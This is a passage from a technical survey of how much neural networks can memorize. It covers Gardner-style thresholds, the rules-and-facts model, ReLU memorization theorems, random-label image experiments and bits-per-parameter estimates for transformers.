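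For size, horizontal position and vertical position, the capacity rose from the raw pixels to the visual area V4, and again to the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of processing. The formula matched direct numerical estimates. An earlier study of the same recordings had found the same order of the three stages by training decoders and measuring their errors on new images. The capacity is easier to interpret than those errors because it gives the number of neurons a readout needs for a given accuracy. However, with only five sets per property, these measurements are far from the limit of many sets, where the theory has a sharp threshold.

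### Mostly a rule, partly random

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) mixes rule-based and random labels. Each input is a random Gaussian vector. With probability 1 − ε its label follows a rule, the sign of u·x for a hidden vector u, and with probability ε it is a coin toss. Here ε is the random share of the labels, not a tolerance. The random labels stand for facts that a network must memorize, such as the name of a capital city. A network succeeds only if it applies the rule to new inputs and recalls the random labels it saw in training.

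If ε = 0, the vector u itself fits every label, so there is no upper limit on the load. If ε = 1, the limit is Cover's 2. The threshold in between follows from the accounting behind Gardner's formula, in which 1/α is the mean squared correction a pattern needs. Suppose the weight vector has a component of size ρ along u, in units of its remaining length. This component uses only one of the N directions, so it costs almost nothing. It raises the stability of a pattern by ρs, where |s| is the pattern's distance from the rule's boundary and s is positive if the label agrees with the rule. The other directions contribute a standard normal variable z and have to correct what is still missing:

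1/α = minimum over ρ of the average of max(z − ρs, 0)².

The best choice is ρ = α(1 − ε)/π, which gives

1 = α [ ½ − ((1 − ε)/π) arctan(α(1 − ε)/π) ].

Farné and colleagues derived this equation from their theory of training with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), as the penalty on the weights goes to zero. The hinge loss reaches zero whenever a separating hyperplane exists, so its threshold is also the load above which no such hyperplane exists.

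| Random share of labels | Threshold, patterns per weight | Random labels fitted, per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 20% | 2.99 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 3.81 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 0.085 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 0.019 |

The threshold rises because a larger ρ makes every pattern whose label agrees with the rule easier to fit. When ρ is large, only those nearest the rule's boundary still need correction, a fraction proportional to 1/ρ. But half of the random labels contradict the rule, and each of these needs a squared correction of about ρ². Averaged over all patterns, the squared correction is then roughly ερ²/2 plus a constant divided by ρ. This average is smallest when ρ grows like ε^(−1/3), so the threshold grows at the same rate, approximately as (2π²/(3ε))^(1/3). Reducing the random share by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the threshold only about tenfold.

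The last column of the table shows that a neuron can store only 0.38 random labels per weight when it also has to fit nine rule-based labels for every random one. The capacity for random labels is therefore not fixed at two per weight.

With the squared loss, the threshold for a linear neuron is 1, the same as for regression, at every ε above zero, because a label of +1 or −1 is not a linear function of the input even when it follows the rule. With 10% random labels and a load of 2.2, a neuron trained with the squared loss misclassifies about 20% of the random labels, while one trained with the hinge loss fits them all. At a load of exactly 1, a neuron trained with the squared loss and no penalty fits every label but predicts the labels of new inputs no better than chance.

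### Learning the rule and storing the facts

A single neuron cannot do both tasks well. With weights equal to u, it gets half of the random labels wrong, and fitting those labels turns its weights away from u. Farné and colleagues show that a very wide network with random, fixed hidden weights can do much better. Only the last layer is trained. With a vanishing penalty, the network fits all the labels at any load α, now measured in patterns per input dimension, because the number of adjustable weights is unlimited.

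How well such a network also learns the rule depends on its activation function. The linear part of the function lets the network learn the rule, and the nonlinear part lets it memorize the facts. For the squared loss, there is an ideal ratio of the linear part's size to the nonlinear part's, at which the network fits every label and also predicts as well as any network of this type can with this loss. With 10% random labels, the ideal ratio is 1.03, while ReLU units have a ratio of 1.66 and erf units 3.25. Because both are more linear than the ideal, the penalty that gives them the best predictions also prevents them from fitting some of the facts.

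One experiment used 6,144 training photographs, with cats and dogs labeled by the rule and the 1,228 automobiles labeled at random. The researchers trained convolutional networks, a standard architecture for images, then froze all but the last layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the network with the best predictions failed to reproduce many of the random labels. With the features learned by a four-layer network, the best predictor still reproduced all of them. The experiment doesn't show how training produces such features or whether depth is responsible.

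For real data, the random-label capacity is most useful as a baseline. A neuron with 1,000 weights that fits 2,200 patterns has almost certainly found a relation between inputs and labels. But the baseline does not predict how many correctly labeled examples the neuron can fit. When only 0.1% of the labels are random, that number may be nine times higher than when all are, while a neuron can fit fewer endpoints of long segments than unrelated points. Predicting the number requires knowing how the labels depend on the inputs, and in a network that learns features, that relation changes during training.

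## Deeper networks: parameter-counting theorems and measured capacity

Nobody has established an exact threshold like Gardner's for networks with several trained nonlinear layers. The calculations for committee machines describe all the weights through a few overlaps, which works because there are far fewer hidden units than inputs. In an ordinary deep network, the layers have similar widths, and training changes the inputs to every layer after the first.

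The closest sharp result is for linear networks. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), a d × d weight matrix must link each of p random input vectors to its own output vector. An earlier paper from the same year conjectured that such a matrix exists when p ln p is below d²/2. *Factual recall* proves the threshold for a simplified version of the problem, shows that it can be reached in the original problem, and extends the results to two-layer linear models.

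Gardner's law for large margins gives the same value. It puts the capacity at about 1/κ² patterns per weight for a large margin κ. The correct output must score higher than about p random competitors, the best of which lies about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above zero, so κ is about √(2 ln p) and the capacity is about 1/(2 ln p) links per weight. With d = 1,000, the million weights can store about 46,500 links. Each link selects one of about 46,500 outputs, which takes 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds about 0.72 bits per weight.

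*Deep ReLU networks* (2024) covers many nonlinear layers, but it bounds how much the layers must widen for different inputs to give different outputs, not how many labels the network can fit. For fitting labels, theorems give network sizes that are enough for any labels, and experiments measure how much trained networks can store. In both, P is again the number of patterns and N the number of weights, now counted over all layers and including biases.

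### One weight per example

In 1988 Eric Baum showed that a network with one hidden layer of about P/d threshold neurons can fit any binary labels of P points in general position in d dimensions. The construction splits the points with the rarer label, at most P/2 of them, into groups of d. For each group, there is a hyperplane that passes through its d points and misses all the others. Two neurons, each using a slightly shifted copy of this hyperplane, detect the points in the thin slab between the copies, so each group needs two neurons. Each neuron has d input weights, so the network has about one input weight per example. For 50,000 color photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, about 17 such neurons are enough.

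*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) observes that four times as many ReLU neurons can fit arbitrary real labels. The individual weights in these constructions are far larger than necessary, so the paper proposes a training procedure that fits the labels approximately with weights of nearly optimal size.

A second construction, by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, needs 2P + d weights and works for any distinct points. All hidden neurons share one direction, chosen so that the points have different projections onto it. The bias of the k-th neuron lies just below the k-th smallest projection, so the neuron responds only to the k-th point and those after it. One can then set the output weights in the same order, and each new weight fits one more label without changing the network's output on earlier points.

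*Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) cites Eduardo Sontag's 1997 theorem that a network able to fit every binary labeling of every set of P distinct points needs at least (P − 1)/2 weights. Without further assumptions, the number of weights must therefore grow at least linearly with P.

### Many labels in one weight

Far fewer weights are enough if the points are at least a minimum distance apart. Park and colleagues first showed this, using about P^(2/3) weights. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) reduced the number to √P, up to logarithmic factors, with a network 12 neurons wide but very deep.

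Their network stores the labels in the digits of its weights. Suppose eight examples have the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Read as a binary number, this list is 178, so a single weight can hold all eight. To recover the labels, the network divides the weight by 256, which gives 0.10110010 in binary. Doubling this number moves the first digit in front of the point, where a few ReLU neurons can copy and remove it. Another doubling exposes the second digit. The network extracts the digits one after another, using a fixed number of neurons for each, so a longer number requires a deeper network.

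The network must also determine which digit belongs to the input. It first projects the inputs onto a line and stretches the line until any two points are at least 2 apart, so that rounding down gives each point its own integer. It then divides the points into about √(P log P) groups of neighbors. For each group, one weight stores the integers of its points and another stores their labels in the same order. The network finds the input's group, compares the input's integer with each stored one, and outputs the label at the matching position.

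A million examples form about 4,500 groups of 224 points. If the points lie in a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions and are at least 0.1 apart, each integer takes 49 binary digits. The weight that stores a group's labels has 224 digits, and the weight that stores its integers has about 11,000.

### Counting bits

This network uses bits inefficiently, since its special weights contain about 50 million binary digits to store a million binary labels. Nearly all of those digits encode the positions of the points. The network's saving over using one weight per example also becomes large only beyond a million examples, because reading 11,000 digits takes thousands of layers.

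Rounding destroys most of the stored labels, because a standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and could keep at most 24 of the 224 labels in a group. For a fixed architecture, the counting argument that limited binary weights to one label each also limits B-bit weights to B labels each. A network of any depth therefore needs at least 31,250 weights of 32 bits to fit most labelings of a million examples.

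The number of weights alone is therefore a misleading measure of capacity. A single weight with a thousand bits can store a thousand labels, which is a load of 1,000 labels per weight but only one label per bit. Vardi and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, P/B weights of B bits each are necessary and sufficient to fit P labels, for any B up to √P. Using more bits per weight does not reduce the number of weights further, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with N weights is at most of order N² at any precision.

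The points must also not be too close together, because telling nearby points apart takes more digits. Siegel proves that if the minimum distance is exponentially small in P, a deep ReLU network again needs weights in proportion to P, at least P/6 of them.

The proof places the points on a line, at P/2 pairs of neighboring positions on a grid of T positions, and gives the two points in each pair opposite labels. A network's size limits how many times its output can change sign along the line, so each pattern of signs on the grid fits relatively few choices of pairs. Fitting every choice takes a number of sign patterns that grows like T^(P/2). A network with N weights can produce only a number that grows like a power of T, with an exponent proportional to N. When T is exponentially large, the network can therefore fit every choice only if N is at least P/6.

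A network also needs far fewer weights to store labels than to store the inputs. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with a random, fixed hidden layer, trained with the squared loss on 100 photographs of frogs and trucks. The training error reached zero once there were as many trained weights as photographs. Recovering the photographs from the weights became possible only when there were more weights than pixel values in all the photographs combined, about 307,000. With ten times that many weights, the reconstructions closely resembled the originals.

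### Width against depth

Vardi and colleagues also showed that a network of depth L needs about P/L weights. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out the trade-off for networks of adjustable width W. If δ is the minimum distance between points in a ball of radius 1 and C is the number of classes, their network can fit any labels with

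W²L² ln W ≤ constant × P (ln(1/δ) + ln C).

Like the network of Vardi and colleagues, it packs points and labels into long numbers, but it reads several points from a number at once. Each extra digit extracted in one step doubles the number of neurons needed, so a wider network can extract more digits per step and be shallower.

When δ shrinks like a power of 1/P and the number of classes C is at most a power of P, suitable widths bring the product WL down to about √P. Yang and Yang's lower bounds show that no smaller order is possible when C grows like a power of P. With fewer classes, a logarithmic gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. The number of weights is about W²L, so fitting the same number of examples with a tenth of the depth takes ten times the width and ten times as many weights. If the points are exponentially close, W²L must be at least proportional to P, and extra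 depth no longer reduces the number of weights needed.

### Every data set and typical data

These theorems guarantee that a large enough network can fit every labeling of every data set that meets their conditions, but they determine the required size only up to a constant or logarithmic factor. Gardner's theory gives the constant, but only for almost all random data sets.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that a model with VC dimension d can produce fewer than half of the possible labelings of any P points when P > 2d + 1. Its capacity for random labels is therefore at most about 2d, a limit that the perceptron reaches.

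Random Gaussian inputs are far enough apart for Vardi and colleagues' construction, provided the input dimension is not too large. With exact real weights, a deep enough network with N weights can then fit on the order of N²/ln N random labels, or N/ln N per weight. Deep networks in general therefore have no finite capacity per weight. Defining an exact threshold would require holding either the depth or the precision of the weights fixed as the network grows.

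A particular data set may need a much smaller network than either approach suggests. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) covers each of two classes with balls, which can be large far from the other class but must be small near it. A randomized algorithm then builds a network with two hidden layers of threshold neurons that fits all the labels. The network's size depends on the number of balls, their geometry and the distance between the classes, but not on the number of examples. It grows linearly with the number of balls for one class and only logarithmically with the number for the other. If the labels are random, neighboring points often have different ones, so almost every point may need its own ball. The bound then grows with the number of examples and is worse than the best guarantees for arbitrary labels.

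### Image networks trained on random labels

Zhang and colleagues revived interest in the subject in 2016, when they replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones and retrained well-known image classifiers, which fitted the random labels too. One of the collections was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and the networks trained on it had more than a million weights. A random label out of ten carries 3.3 bits, so these networks stored less than 0.2 bits per weight. The experiment showed that networks of practical size can memorize random labels, but the load was too low to determine the most they can memorize.

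The classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, write that the capacity of such networks is still not well studied. The one earlier theorem they know of requires the layer before the output to have at least as many outputs as there are examples. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which Sablayrolles and colleagues added randomly labeled images until training accuracy dropped.

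In *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026), Attri and Guth measured how the required width and training time change with the amount of data. They trained networks with three convolutional layers and one further hidden layer, at widths from 1/16 to 8 times a base size, on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 examples. The examples were photographs with true labels, photographs with random labels, or images of random pixels. Each of the 240 runs stopped when the network fitted every example or after 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

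With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the required width grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. The number of weights grows approximately as the square of the width, so it grew with powers of about 0.8 for random labels and 1.0 to 1.4 for random pixels. If capacity per weight were constant, the power would be 1. We can't tell from these measurements whether the true power is 1, because there was only one run per setting and the widths increased by factors of two. Between the smallest and the largest data set, a power of 0.4 changes the width by a factor of three, or about one and a half doublings.

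Attri and Guth recorded how many epochs networks of four times the base width took to reach 95% accuracy. Their results follow the formula a + b/P, where P is the number of training images. For random labels, a is about 35 and b about 75,000, so training takes about 59 epochs with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. They find it surprising that each example needs fewer presentations when the network has to memorize more unrelated ones. Multiplying the formula by P gives the total number of presentations, which is 35 per example plus a fixed 75,000 (about 700 gradient steps at their batch size). A start-up phase of constant length would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

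Attri and Guth also tried increasing the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the amount of data. Networks four times the base width then failed to memorize 12,500 or more random-pixel images within 100 epochs, although networks with the same number of weights had learned them when both settings were fixed.

Twenty networks were trained from different random starting weights until they fitted the same random labels, and they gave confident but different predictions on new images. We would expect this from Cover's result on ambiguous inputs, since random labels leave the response to most new inputs undetermined.

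### Bits per parameter in transformers

Language models are usually transformers, networks that read a sequence of words or word fragments and predict the next one. Researchers measure their capacity in bits. If a label is equally likely to be any of V possibilities, a random guess is right with probability 1/V. A model that gives the correct label probability p has stored log₂V + log₂p bits about that example. With V = 115, a correct prediction made with certainty counts for 6.8 bits, a probability of one half counts for 5.8, and a confident wrong answer counts for a negative amount. Random labels follow no rule the model could learn, so the sum over a random data set is the total it has memorized.

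In *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model could hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. On real text, the models memorized until they reached this capacity. With more data, they memorized less about individual examples and began to generalize.

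Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts instead of random data. Their models read synthetic facts up to 1,000 times each and stored about 2 bits per parameter across different architectures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the two estimates and cites a separate study in which the number of facts a model could store also depended on the number of training epochs.

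*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, May 2026) reports a much lower value of 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval from 0.766 to 0.825. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers with about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters on 1,000 to 9,300 random examples, in 96 runs covering six model sizes, eight data sizes and two random seeds. For each model size, they took the largest number of bits stored on any data set, averaged over the two seeds. The reported value is the slope of a straight line fitted to these six results against parameter count.

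A separate set of experiments measured how long memorization takes. If f is the number of bits in the labels divided by the model's estimated capacity, the number of epochs until the model classified 99% of the training examples correctly was approximately

12 × e^(11f).

This gives about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity, 340 at three tenths and 3,100 at half. No run above f = 0.51 reached 99% accuracy within the limit. The fit averages only the successful runs, about three quarters of the total, so it probably understates the time near the limit. An exponential also stays finite at every load, whereas the dynamical theories of simpler networks predict that training time diverges at a threshold. These data are not enough to distinguish the two.

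Capacity also does not determine whether a model memorizes labels that follow a rule. On division modulo a prime number, models with enough capacity to memorize all the training labels often learned the rule before they would have memorized the examples. Only larger models, which memorize faster, memorized the examples first and learned the rule later. This delayed learning is called grokking.

### What a measured maximum shows

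A measured maximum is a lower bound on what the architecture can store, since training found weights that store that much, but it is not an upper bound. In a ReLU committee machine, gradient descent stopped finding perfect fits before the number of labels reached the calculated capacity, and the same may happen in larger transformers. The only general upper bound comes from the precision of the weights. For 32-bit weights it is 32 bits per parameter, far above every measured value.

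| Network and data | Bits per weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, real weights, random binary labels | 2 | Theorem |
| One neuron, weights of ±1, random binary labels | 0.833 | Theorem |
| Wide ReLU tree, random binary labels | 2.65 | Replica calculation |
| Linear associative memory, random pairs | 0.72 | Conjecture, partly proved |
| Small transformers, random labels | 0.785 | Measured by Song and Ye |
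| Language models, synthetic facts | about 2 | Measured by Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Language models, random data | about 3.6 | Measured by Morris and colleagues |

The first four values are limits for all possible weights, while the last three depend on the training procedure. Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both make memorization harder. Their models were also at least 24 times smaller than the smallest ones of Morris and colleagues. No experiment has separated these effects, so the gap between 0.785 and 3.6 bits is not evidence that small transformers have a lower capacity per parameter. Memorization also appeared two to fourteen times faster in Song and Ye's experiments when they measured training accuracy with dropout switched off.

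Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding their models' weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity. The same rounding would erase most of the labels in Vardi and colleagues' construction, which packs them into weights with many digits. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity in the trained models from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, even though 4-bit weights can hold 2. Training therefore appears to spread the information over the leading digits of many weights. This fits the finding that measured capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can ever find a network that memorizes with far fewer weights than examples.
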